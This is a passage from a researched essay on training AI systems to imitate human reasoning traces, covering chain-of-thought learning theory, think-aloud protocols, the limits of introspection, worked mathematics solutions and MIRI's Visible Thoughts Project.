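where D is a relative of the VC dimension for rules with more than two possible outputs, and δ is the accepted risk that training fails. This is what it takes to learn the rule for a single next token. A longer trace has more places to go wrong, but it also shows the same rule at work more often. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses the same all-or-nothing standard and looks for simple, efficient algorithms that need as few examples as possible.

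### How much a single trace reveals

The value of a trace depends on how well it separates the right method from wrong ones. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this directly. For two candidate methods, h₁ and h₂, they define

I(h₁, h₂) = −ln P(h₁ and h₂ give the same trace and the same answer)

where P is the probability over random questions. The information I(ε) of a whole set of methods is the smallest such value between the true method and any candidate that gets more than a share ε of the answers wrong. It describes the wrong method that is hardest to catch.

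A candidate of that kind survives one random example with probability at most e^(−I), and m examples with probability at most e^(−mI). If there are N candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most N × e^(−mI). To make this smaller than δ, the developer needs

m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

With answers alone, ε takes the place of I(ε).

Suppose there are a million candidates and the developer wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. With answers alone, the developer needs about 1,680 examples. But two methods that agree on nearly all their answers can still produce different traces almost every time. Suppose every candidate with an error rate of 1% or more gives the same trace and answer as the true method on at most half the questions. Then I is at least −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and 25 examples are enough.

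The gain varies widely between problems. Altabaa and colleagues simulated the learning of small automata, machines that move between a few states as they read a string and then accept or reject it. The trace was the sequence of states, and the strings were ten symbols long. The formula predicted that one example with a trace was worth about 600 without, and the simulations found a gain of between 100 and 1,000. Most of the information was in the early part of the trace. For a threshold rule applied 16 times in a row, the predicted gain was only about 6, and the simulated gain was about 5. A trace that has nothing to do with how the method reaches its answers gives no gain, even if it looks careful.

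### Traces that people actually produce

These guarantees require that every trace is complete and comes from the same rule, that the learner can represent this rule, and that the rule always continues the same text in the same way. Records of human reasoning do not reliably meet any of these conditions.

The condition that the text so far determines the next step is probably the least realistic. A chess player picks a move to calculate for reasons she can't state, and two players with identical notes may continue differently. The fine-tuning loss allows a language model to spread its probability over several continuations. The model then learns how often people choose each one, but perhaps not when or why. Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their model, which allows only one correct output even though a theorem may have many valid proofs.

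When people work through the same problem in different ways, a learner can need many more examples. In the 32-bit puzzle, suppose that every solver takes the 16 secret positions in a random order. Each secret position then matches the first running total in about 53% of examples, and any other position in 50%. Comparing positions with that total would take more than 10,000 examples, instead of 16, to tell the two kinds apart with 99% confidence. A better learning method could need far fewer, since the steps still use the same positions overall. If each solver keeps to one order and the developer records who wrote each trace, 16 examples per solver are again enough. Recording who wrote each trace takes little effort, so it is probably worthwhile.

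Hanneke and colleagues introduce their subject by imagining a student who learns more from watching a master mathematician test examples and abandon approaches than from the polished proofs. False starts like these fit the theory as long as the trace includes whatever made the solver turn back. The solver in the Game of 24 gave up on 8 × 4 − 8 because she hadn't used the 7. A learner can pick up that reason if she states it, but sees an unexplained jump if she silently starts again.

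Traces can even do harm. Altabaa and colleagues prove that traces never increase the number of examples needed when the learner can represent the true method, including its steps. But a learner may be able to match people's answers without being able to match their steps. Choosing the candidate that best fits the traces can then give no guarantee about the answers, and the developer would do better to train on the answers alone. This could easily happen with human traces, because a model given only text has to predict steps that came partly from tacit reasoning.

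Altabaa and colleagues also suggest designing traces so that different methods look as different as possible, just as error-correcting codes keep messages distinguishable despite noise. This would suit Ought's purpose better than Conjecture's, because people who write in a format designed for learners may no longer be recording how they think.

A developer can't use these formulas to calculate how many human traces to buy. They assume a learner that treats every candidate method as equally plausible, while a language model has already been trained on much of what people have published. That training has in effect ruled out most candidates, which may be why a few dozen traces can be enough to change how a model reasons. The theory is more useful for deciding what to pay for. Filling in several missing steps may be worth more than another trace with the same gap, and a trace that distinguishes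 between plausible methods is worth more than one that any method would produce.

### Copying someone who goes on learning

Even a complete trace covers a limited stretch of work, and the person who wrote it keeps learning afterwards. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that imitation can copy a snapshot of a reasoner but not the way the reasoner continues to learn. He meant lasting changes that build on each other, like those that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert at 35.

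Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error. A developer trains a transformer to predict the program's moves over a million steps as the program improves, then freezes the transformer's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Byrnes doubts that the transformer would keep improving and discover strategies that the program never showed. The program improved by repeatedly changing its own weights, and the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in the temporary values it computes as it reads. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program, including the learning algorithm that produced the moves, but Byrnes thinks no practical imitator could.

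Byrnes put the same point more sharply in an exchange about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. He imagined training AlphaZero to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then training a transformer on snapshots taken throughout its rise from 0 to 2500. The transformer would then have to keep improving to 3500 with no further training and no self-play. (A player rated 1,000 points above an opponent should take about 99.7% of the points.) Byrnes is confident that it would fail. He puts a person's progress from confusion to expertise over months in the same category, so a model trained on her recorded reasoning might reason as she did in March or April without being able to make the kind of progress she made in between.

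One reply is that a model can write notes to itself. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of thought can build on each other, but the model can put a conclusion into words and start from there at the next token. Byrnes answers with another thought experiment, in which all linear algebra is removed from the training text and the finished model is then given a linear algebra textbook to read. He predicts that the model could not build on the subject, because at every token it would process both the book and its own notes with the same weights, which were never trained on linear algebra. He thinks adding the private notes of the mathematicians who invented matrices would not help. His critic thinks a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, so that it has a usable idea of a matrix when it processes later tokens, but nobody has run the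 experiment.

Other critics attribute the limit to the transformer rather than to imitation. A network with a very large internal state that carries over from token to token could in principle store what a learner's weights store. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle but doubts that training would ever find such a solution. Both sides have little evidence. One commenter cited a paper in which an imitator appeared to outperform the learning program it had copied, then conceded that he had misread the graph. Another trained a small recurrent network to imitate a simple strategy for choosing between slot machines over 50 rounds, and reported that it kept learning correctly up to round 100. This is real extrapolation, but the strategy amounts to keeping a few running averages. Success by today's leading models would not settle the question, because developers train them by reinforcement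 learning as well as imitation.

The most important reply for process imitation is that an imitator's weights don't have to stay fixed. Byrnes's opponent in the AlphaZero exchange agreed that current methods would fail the test, but he expects future systems to imitate people over longer periods, including how they learn, and to update their weights as they do so. Byrnes accepts that if a developer could write down a family of learning algorithms that included the human one, imitation could in principle identify it. They disagree about whether anyone could do this in practice.

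If nobody can supply enough recorded reasoning, developers will have to add some other way of learning, and Byrnes points out that this would undercut the case for safety. For example, a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind to them if it then improves by pursuing points.

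## Recording people as they think aloud

The most direct way to get a human trace is to have someone think aloud while working on a problem. Psychologists call the transcript a think-aloud protocol. It can include false starts that people cut from finished texts and steps they would never have written down. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon drew on such transcripts for the General Problem Solver, an AI program they described in 1961. They wrote the program by hand, so a few transcripts were enough. Supervised fine-tuning may need hundreds or thousands, so the price and reliability of each one matter.

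### How a session runs

A researcher starts by choosing a task that calls for the kind of thinking being studied, in a setting where talking does no harm. Ericsson and Simon (1998) point out in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* that a chess player who thought aloud during a match would help her opponent, and a doctor who voiced every diagnosis he considered would frighten the patient. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot avoided the problem by showing strong players positions from games they didn't know and asking them to think aloud while choosing a move. People who do well at this exercise also tend to do well in tournaments, so it probably calls on the same skill. Other researchers have given doctors written case descriptions to diagnose.

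The participant then receives instructions. A typical script, in the *think aloud design kit*, instructs her to say everything she is thinking from the moment she sees the task until she finishes it. She should "act as if you were alone, speaking to yourself loudly", without planning her words or trying to explain them.

The participant then practises on a few easy problems. People, especially students, are used to explaining themselves to others, and practice helps them stop. Ericsson and Simon suggest multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone who is thinking aloud well says things like "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". (Six fours are 24, so she carries the 2. Six twos plus 2 make 14, so 24 times 6 is 144.) Fluent, complete sentences are a bad sign because they suggest that she is talking to an audience.

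If the participant goes quiet during the main task, the researcher reminds her to keep talking. The researcher should ask for nothing more, because a question such as "why did you do that?" would invite an explanation. According to *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students’ Think-Aloud Protocols*, a long silence may mean that the work is taking up all her attention, or that she is doing something so practised that it needs almost none. In the first case, the recording has no speech from the moments when she is thinking hardest.

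Speech-recognition software can now transcribe the recording. The researcher splits the transcript into steps, each usually a single thought or action, and codes it by assigning each step a category from a fixed list. The table shows an invented transcript for the numbers 4, 7, 8, 8, coded roughly as in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| What the solver says | Coded step | Numbers available |
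|---|---|---|
| "Eight fours, thirty-two" | 8 × 4 = 32 | 7, 8, 32 |
| "minus eight, twenty-four" | 32 − 8 = 24 | 7, 24 |
| "oh, the seven" | none | 7, 24 |
| "so, six fours" | subgoal: reach 4 and 6 | 4, 7, 8, 8 |
| "eight over eight, one" | 8/8 = 1 | 1, 4, 7 |
| "seven take one, six" | 7 − 1 = 6 | 4, 6 |
| "and that's it" | 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 |

"Oh, the seven" is the reason she turns back, but this kind of coding leaves it out because it isn't an arithmetic operation. Wurgaft and colleagues give a similar example, "There has to be some multiplication here", which doesn't fit their scheme either. A developer would therefore do better to train on the transcript itself and keep the codes for analysis.

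Finally, two people code some of the same transcripts separately, to see how much the result depends on the coder. Wurgaft and colleagues turn each transcript into a graph, in which every set of available numbers is a point and every operation or subgoal is a line between two points. They count the changes needed to turn one coder's graph into the other's and divide by the size of the graphs. The graph for the table has six points and six lines. If a second coder missed the subgoal, the disagreement would be only 1/12, or about 0.08, even though the subgoal is the only sign that the solver worked backwards.

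### Saying a thought or explaining it

The rule against explaining rests on a theory that Ericsson and Simon set out in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). At any moment, a person is attending to a few items in short-term memory, perhaps four, and can report these directly. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head will at some point attend to the 3 she has to carry and to the intermediate product 315, so she can say them. When she adds 3 and 4, the 7 comes to her without any intermediate step she could report.

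Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation by how much has to happen between having a thought and saying it:

- At Level 1, the thought is already in words, and she says it.
- At Level 2, the thought is in some other form, such as an image, and she has to find words for it. This may slow her down a little, but it brings in nothing that she wasn't already attending to.
- At Level 3, she has to select or produce something extra. A driver who must report only hazards has to keep checking each thought to see whether it counts as one. Someone who must give reasons has to work them out, often for things she did without considering any reason.

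Level 3 changes the thinking because the extra material enters short-term memory and can influence what comes next. Suppose someone interrupts the solver after "eight fours, thirty-two" to ask why she multiplied. While looking for a reason, she notices that 24 is 3 × 8, so she starts trying to make a 3, an idea she might never have had without the question.

This kind of interference mostly improves performance. Ericsson and Simon found that people who explain themselves adopt more orderly methods, which are easier to communicate. That might suit Ought, but it is worse for Conjecture, because the trace then shows how people think when they have to justify every step, and they rarely work that way.

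The theory also predicts that even a good protocol will omit the intermediate results of a well-practised process, because they no longer pass through short-term memory. This fits with how much expert surgeons leave out when they teach. Ericsson and Simon argue that experts can still be useful subjects. In their review, experts voiced planning, evaluation and reasoning that contributed to their superior performance.

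Many existing recordings fail the Level 3 test. Companies often ask people to think aloud while trying out software. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, an international survey, found that most practitioners question participants during the session, ask for particular kinds of comment and skip the practice problems. Such recordings may help find a confusing menu, but they are doubtful as records of undisturbed thought.

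### 640 people play the Game of 24

Older think-aloud studies often had one participant or a few, because coding the transcripts took so long. Wurgaft and colleagues set out to show that software had removed this limit. They recruited 700 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. 640 of them thought aloud, and the other 60 worked without instructions to talk.

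Each person had two practice puzzles and then ten real ones, with up to three minutes for each. They entered their answers with on-screen buttons. Every 20 seconds, a voice detector checked whether participants in the talking group were speaking enough, and prompted them to say more if they weren't. After each puzzle, they rated how fully they had voiced their thoughts, and a rating of 3 or less out of 5 triggered another reminder.

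Even so, many of the recordings were unusable. The 640 talkers produced 6,400, of which 1,240 contained nothing relevant to the puzzle. Wurgaft and colleagues dropped another 174 from people who had already had at least half their recordings excluded, 22 from a puzzle that repeated a practice one, and 17 with corrupted audio. That left 4,947 recordings from 541 people. The losses are unlikely to be random, since people who find it hard to talk and calculate at the same time are probably under-represented, as are moments of intense concentration.

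People who thought aloud solved 49% of the puzzles, against 53% for those who did not. If talking made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.067). Those who thought aloud also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.008). But the same puzzles were hard for both groups. The groups' average times per puzzle had a correlation of 0.95, and their success rates per puzzle matched about as well as those of two random halves of the think-aloud group.

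This is decent evidence that talking slowed people down without changing how they played. It is weaker than you might expect from 640 participants, because the silent group saw only three of the twenty sets of puzzles, and at most 96 talkers had those sets. Filtering could also have affected the comparison, since only talkers could have a puzzle excluded for saying nothing useful.

To code each transcript, Wurgaft and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples and had it write a short program that built the graph. Another program checked the graph for errors, such as using a number that was no longer available, and sent it back for correction up to five times. Two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts by hand for comparison, taking an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes. At that rate, coding all 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, coded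 them in under two hours for $74. All seven models that the researchers tried agreed with the human coders less than the two humans agreed with each other, though the gap was modest for the best models.

The graphs show that people tried addition most often and division least. They solved 20% of the puzzles that require division, compared with 59% of the rest. Of those who failed a puzzle that requires division, 47% never tried dividing. Only 9% of the recordings contained a subgoal. People who set one subgoal did better than those who set none (65% against 53%), but those who set several did no better than those who set none (47%), perhaps because they were already struggling. The results for subgoals and division were weaker or disappeared when other models did the coding, although those models made many more errors.

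From the answers alone, a developer could tell that people are bad at division puzzles, but not that about half of those who failed never considered dividing. Conjecture wanted its systems to make familiar mistakes like these, and the recordings show how one of them arises.

### What a trace costs, and what a cheap one leaves out

Each participant received $6.35 plus 10 cents for every puzzle solved. Base pay for the 640 participants who thought aloud comes to $4,064, or 82 cents per usable trace. Bonuses added at most 13 cents per trace, and Prolific's fees would be extra. Claude's coding added about 1.5 cents per trace. Human coders paid $20 an hour would have cost about $3.30 per trace, four times the base pay.

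At about two minutes each, the usable traces amount to roughly 165 hours of recorded thought and cost about $25 an hour. The price is low partly because of the software and partly because of the puzzle, which anyone who can do arithmetic can play. Everything the player needs is on the screen, the goal never changes, and the program checks each answer immediately. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) has a more varied set of 1,346 usable transcripts, in which people work on story problems, diagnoses and cases, but those problems needed no expertise either.

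Suppose a specialist who charges $150 an hour spends three weeks, or 120 working hours, on a problem. One trace would cost $18,000, and as many traces as Wurgaft and colleagues collected would cost $89 million. In *The think aloud paradigm reveals differences in the content*, people who voiced whatever came to mind produced an average of 1,216 words in ten minutes. At that pace, a 120-hour trace would contain about 875,000 words.

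Money might not be enough to record longer work. Over three weeks, the specialist reads, writes, and talks to colleagues, and it is hard to think aloud while doing any of these. She may think of the answer in the shower, when she isn't being recorded. She also makes decisions that the Game of 24 doesn't require: whether the question is worth pursuing, when the evidence is good enough, and whether to give up on an approach after four days. And she learns as she goes, which Byrnes argued is the part that imitation is least likely to capture. Thousands of two-minute traces contain no examples of these decisions or of learning over weeks.

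One way to cover longer work is to record people in the software they already use. *PointAloud* (2026) builds on "think-aloud computing", in which people voice their reasoning as they work and the system stores what they say. Users benefit too, for example by getting a record of why they made a design decision, so they may be willing to talk without payment. But documenting decisions for others also gives users a reason to explain them, which takes them back to Level 3.

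### Whether talking changes the thinking

Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that explaining one's thoughts affects performance, but simply voicing them does not. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes the largest test of this prediction, a meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox and colleagues (2011). When participants only had to voice their current thoughts, the effect on performance was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03). They did better when they had to supply something more, such as an explanation. Ericsson co-wrote the meta-analysis, so it was not an independent test of his theory, but the studies included nearly 3,500 people.

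An average close to zero can hide harm in some tasks. Peebles (2013) had people interpret line graphs showing three variables, either silently or while thinking aloud, and those who thought aloud understood the graphs significantly less well. Reading a graph is largely visual, so putting it into words may have interfered. Equal scores also don't prove that people thought the same way, since someone thinking aloud could switch to a method that is easier to describe and get just as many answers right. The matching difficulty of puzzles in the Game of 24 is better evidence against such a switch than an average score is, because a new method would probably have made different puzzles hard.

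People who describe a face they have seen become worse at recognising it afterwards, an effect psychologists call "verbal overshadowing". Ericsson (2002) argues in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity* that his and Simon's theory can accommodate the effect. Describing a face means picking out features that the speaker never attended to separately, which would make it Level 3.

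Insight problems, where the answer seems to come all at once, are a harder case. Kiyokawa and Dienes, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, describe two views. One is that insight depends on its own implicit processes, so talking should disrupt it. The other is that insight works like any other problem solving, so talking should do no special harm. If the first view is right, a collection of spoken traces would under-represent insight, because people would have fewer insights while talking, and those they did have would appear in the recordings without any steps leading up to them.

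Some thoughts may not be in words. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that sounds at random moments and asks what was in their experience just before it went off. Some describe a definite thought that came without words or images, which he calls unsymbolised thinking. Ericsson and Simon can treat this as Level 2, since the person can still find words for it. But the person is then translating the thought for the recording, so two people might have very different experiences and both say "try six fours", producing identical transcripts.

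### Whether people know how they think

Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between Ericsson and Simon and the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson as typical of how polarised opinion about introspection had become. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't say what influenced their judgements, so when asked for reasons they give a plausible cause, and are right only when it happens to be the real one.

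In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. The expected answer was "Tide". On average, word pairs of this kind doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

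Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a problem-solving experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked past. They typically then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, credited an image of monkeys swinging through trees. When Maier also gave some people a useless hint, all of them said that it had helped and that the real one had not.

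Ericsson and Simon replied that most of the studies collected reports after the event, often when the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. In many, researchers asked participants why they had done something, which people can answer from general knowledge without remembering anything. Some effects appeared only as a difference between two groups, and participants could not report from memory how they would have behaved in the other group. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, which is what thinking aloud records. Reports made at the time also tend to match behaviour. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

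The reply is a convincing defence of what people say while they work, but accurate reports can still omit where an idea came from, which is a problem for process imitation. If Maier's participants had been thinking aloud, the transcript might have contained "swing it" shortly after the hint but no mention of the hint. Every word would be accurate, yet a model would be trained on an idea with no recorded source. A video camera would help in this case because it would show the cord moving, and a screen recording could do the same for work on a computer. Neither would show that an idea came from a half-remembered problem from school.

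Later experiments suggest that Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic about some kinds of decision. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained each person's choices was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in a second, and 0.57 in a third that used films. Morris and colleagues also described the home-rental study to 147 decision scientists, whose guesses of the correlation averaged 0.44. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, earlier research typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

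About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People might also have inferred their weights from their own choices, so Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to someone else and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the people who made the choices knew something that an observer couldn't infer.

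They were less good at saying how they had combined the attributes. Some had weighed all of them, while others had used shortcuts, such as looking only at the attribute they cared about most. Only 35% to 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. This is discouraging for process imitation, which needs the procedure even more than the list of things that mattered. The task also made self-knowledge easier, because the attributes were named on the screen, unlike the position of a pair of stockings.

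Developers should treat a spoken trace as evidence of a person's thinking and check it against other data. Ericsson and Simon give more weight to a specific subgoal that a participant mentions unprompted than to one she confirms when asked. A trace is also more credible if it fits her timing, eye movements or button presses. These checks can expose a false step in the trace, but they're much less likely to reveal that she left a step out.

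### Speech recorded in a brain scanner

Some researchers record speech and brain activity together, which might give clues to what happens between the words. The usual method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. *An fMRI dataset of verbalized spontaneous thought with annotated transcripts* covers 118 people who each spent ten minutes in a scanner saying whatever came to mind. It matches the timing of every word to the scans and includes a language model's ratings of each thought's emotional and sensory content. In *Speaking Well and Feeling Good*, people did much the same for seven minutes while lying in a noisy scanner.

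The first of these collections contains about 20 hours of speech. It was made to study mind-wandering, so the reasoning z has no problem x or answer y to go with it. The scans are also slow compared with thought, because blood oxygen rises and falls over several seconds. The solver in the Game of 24 can take two or three steps in that time. An earlier study of the same recordings looked at brain activity when people moved from one thought to another. That could help split a transcript into steps, but it wouldn't supply a step that the speaker left out.

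*Real-time fMRI-triggered experience sampling* tests a system that analyses brain activity as it happens and asks the person about her thoughts when the scan suggests her attention has turned away from the outside world. A researcher could in principle use the same method to ask about a silence at the most informative moment, rather than when a timer runs out. But few kinds of expert work can be done lying still in a scanner, and scanner time costs far more than a participant on Prolific.

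### Training on what people said

Nobody appears to have published a language model trained at scale on think-aloud transcripts. The nearest work uses people's reported thoughts for something else.

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 72 people thinking aloud while choosing between gambles as input to a language model, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B. For each person, the model generated short programs that might explain the choices, then used their results to try to improve on the best one. Programs generated from both the transcript and the choices predicted held-out choices better than programs generated from the choices alone for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant.

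For 69.4% of participants, adding the transcripts also changed which family the best program belonged to. For example, the program based on choices alone might compare the two gambles' gains, losses and probabilities directly, while the program based on transcripts as well might combine them within each gamble first. Some of these changes could be chance, because a language model's proposals vary from run to run. Still, the result fits the theory that several methods can produce the same answers and that recorded steps help to choose between them. LLaMA's weights never changed, so it did not learn to think like any of the participants.

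Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to training in *ThoughtTrace*. They had 1,058 people chat with AI systems about tasks of their own choosing and privately type their reasons for each message and their reactions to each reply, producing 10,174 recorded thoughts. When a model was shown these thoughts, its predictions of what users would do next improved by a relative 41.7%. They also used the thoughts to guide rewrites of the assistant's replies, and report that this raised the win rate by 25.6%. But the training taught an assistant to give users what they wanted, not to reproduce their thinking. The typed reasons are also Level 3 reports. Jin and colleagues mention another project that trained simulated users on synthetic thoughts because real ones weren't available.

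Developers of speech models have run into the same shortage. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) found no suitable large public dataset of spoken reasoning. The researchers started with 1.8 million written examples containing reasoning from Codex, an OpenAI model, kept those with shorter questions, and had a language model rewrite them for speech. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) also says recorded spoken reasoning is scarce, and lists several models trained on text that software read aloud. Even the system in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) gets its spoken remarks from a small language model, and the first remark mainly fills the silence while the main model works.

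Far more human answers have been recorded than human reasoning. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the model they started from. They trained for outcome imitation, with nearly 600 times as many responses as Wurgaft and colleagues have usable traces.

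A small experiment with spoken traces would not be expensive, because Wurgaft and colleagues have released their data. A developer could fine-tune one model on the transcripts and another on tidy solutions to the same puzzles, then test both on new puzzles. If the first model had learned people's habits, it should do much worse on puzzles that need division, and its traces should often contain no attempt to divide. If it solved those puzzles as easily as the rest, it would be a better player but would not be imitating the people in the recordings.

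## Paying people to write out their thoughts

A developer can also pay people to write down their reasoning. Writing suits some tasks that are hard to talk through, such as composing a story, and it needs no transcription. But writers have time to tidy up their reasoning, and what they leave in depends largely on what the developer asked for.

### Worked solutions in mathematics

GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems from 2021, are among the best-known collections of human-written solutions. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) describes GSM8K, about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI paid contractors to write. Freelancers hired through the website Upwork wrote the first thousand. Surge AI, a company that finds people to write and label data, supplied the rest.

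Contractors wrote problems and their solutions, and could start from questions that GPT-3 had generated. OpenAI told them to explain their work as fully as possible, in their own style, and not to reuse a setting or template. The training set has 7,473 problems, each taking two to eight steps to solve.

In one of the problems, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96, and divides 96 by 16 to get 6. It contains no unnecessary steps or failed attempts. The contractor had made up the problem, or adapted one that GPT-3 generated, so she probably knew how to solve it before she started writing the solution.

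Other contractors then solved every problem from scratch, and OpenAI repaired or discarded any problem where the answers differed. (In a second check on a smaller sample, 1.7% of problems still produced disagreements.) These contractors had to work out problems they hadn't seen. But the check compared only their final answers, so the dataset contains the explanations but no record of how these contractors solved the problems.

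For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 of them for training. They credit the "competition mathematics community" with curating the set but don't name the people who wrote the solutions. Many of the problems are on Art of Problem Solving, a website for people who enjoy such competitions. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) took 14,223 solutions to 6,469 problems from that site, all contributed by participants. Enthusiasts may well have written the solutions in MATH for other enthusiasts too.

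One problem is to find the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a and b are positive numbers with a > b and ab = 8. The solution starts by rewriting a² + b² as (a − b)² + 16, which works because 2ab = 16. The fraction then becomes (a − b) + 16/(a − b), and a standard inequality shows that this is never less than 8. Nearly all of the difficulty is in thinking of the first step, but the solution gives no hint of how anyone came up with it.

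Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that models would learn problem-solving heuristics from the many examples in MATH. The solutions show heuristics being applied, but they don't show anyone choosing between them or choosing badly. When six university students tried 20 of the test problems in an hour, they got between 8 and 18 right, so there must have been plenty of failed attempts. Training a model on MATH would not expose it to any of those attempts.

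### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, offered $1.2 million for a dataset of written thoughts. It hypothesized that training language models to produce such thoughts would make the models easier to understand.

MIRI wanted to collect the thoughts of people writing interactive stories, in which a player types what her character does and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Language models were already playing the dungeon master in games such as AI Dungeon. MIRI chose this task because models were good at writing English and an unusually introspective author could plausibly explain why she wrote the next passage as she did. It had tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly.

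In MIRI's example, the hero has just arrived at a magical academy that zombies are about to attack. On the way to breakfast with his roommate Lior, he hears a shout and asks what it was. Before answering, the dungeon master decides that a student called Morven has found a zombie and will try to burn it. Lior can recognise the voice but can't know about the zombie. The player then reads only that Lior thinks it sounded like Morven, a fire mage, and hopes the academy won't go up in flames. Authors marked each kind of thought differently:

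| Kind of thought | Marking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning inside the fictional world | plain text | Lior doesn't know that Morven has a good reason to shout |
| Reasoning about the story | parentheses | The shout should introduce the premise |
| Facts to remember | square brackets | Morven is an aggressive fire mage |
| Noticing that the thinking has stalled | curly braces | The plot has no obvious way forward, so go back and rethink it |

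Thoughts in curly braces were optional. They are the closest thing in the format to the backtracking that published text usually lacks.

The format also allowed for tacit reasoning. In a later guide for authors, MIRI explained that the dungeon master needn't justify every detail. In the guide's example, the dungeon master decides in the thoughts that the hero will meet a magical creature in the woods, then makes it a centaur in the story text. The dungeon master never explains that choice, and the author may not have known the reason for it.

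MIRI wanted runs of about 1,000 steps, where each step is one round between dungeon master and player. A step would have roughly 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story, so a run would be about 300,000 words. MIRI expected a skilled author to write one in two months. At that rate, 100 runs would total 30 million words and take 200 months of writing, or nearly 17 years, though MIRI guessed about 20.

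MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs, or $20 a step (6.7 cents a word). It offered another $1 million to whoever could organise 100 more, or $10 a step (3.3 cents a word). In March 2023, it withdrew the larger prizes and set the rate for all new runs at $10 a step. One commenter had objected from the start that 3.3 cents a word was too low, because most publications pay writers 6 to 10 cents and a published story also helps a career. However, MIRI required only a world that responded coherently to the characters, not polished prose.

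MIRI's full dataset would have been thirty million words, or about 40 million tokens. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, a family of models it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 900,000 times as many. Buying that much text at 3.3 cents a word would cost about $900 billion, so nobody can replace pretraining text with commissioned thoughts. MIRI's dataset could still have been useful for fine-tuning, which needs far less text.

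### Why the project closed

The length of the runs drew the most detailed criticism. A researcher who trained large open models pointed out that models at the time could process about 2,048 tokens at once, while a run would have around 400,000. She expected many short, varied stories to teach a model more than a few long ones. It would also be easier to find 1,000 people to write 60 pages each than 100 people to write 600 each, and less would be lost when a writer gave up.

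Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answered that a long story is easier to write per step than a short one, because the author can start from a premise and make things up as she goes. He also wanted a dataset for future systems that could follow a plot for hundreds of pages. He was right about the systems, since leading models can now read a whole run at once. But an author risked spending two months on a run only for MIRI to reject it or for others to take the ten prizes first. Yudkowsky said he would gladly pay for shorter runs in proportion to their length. The first partial run to meet the standard, in January 2022, had 266 steps and earned $5,320.

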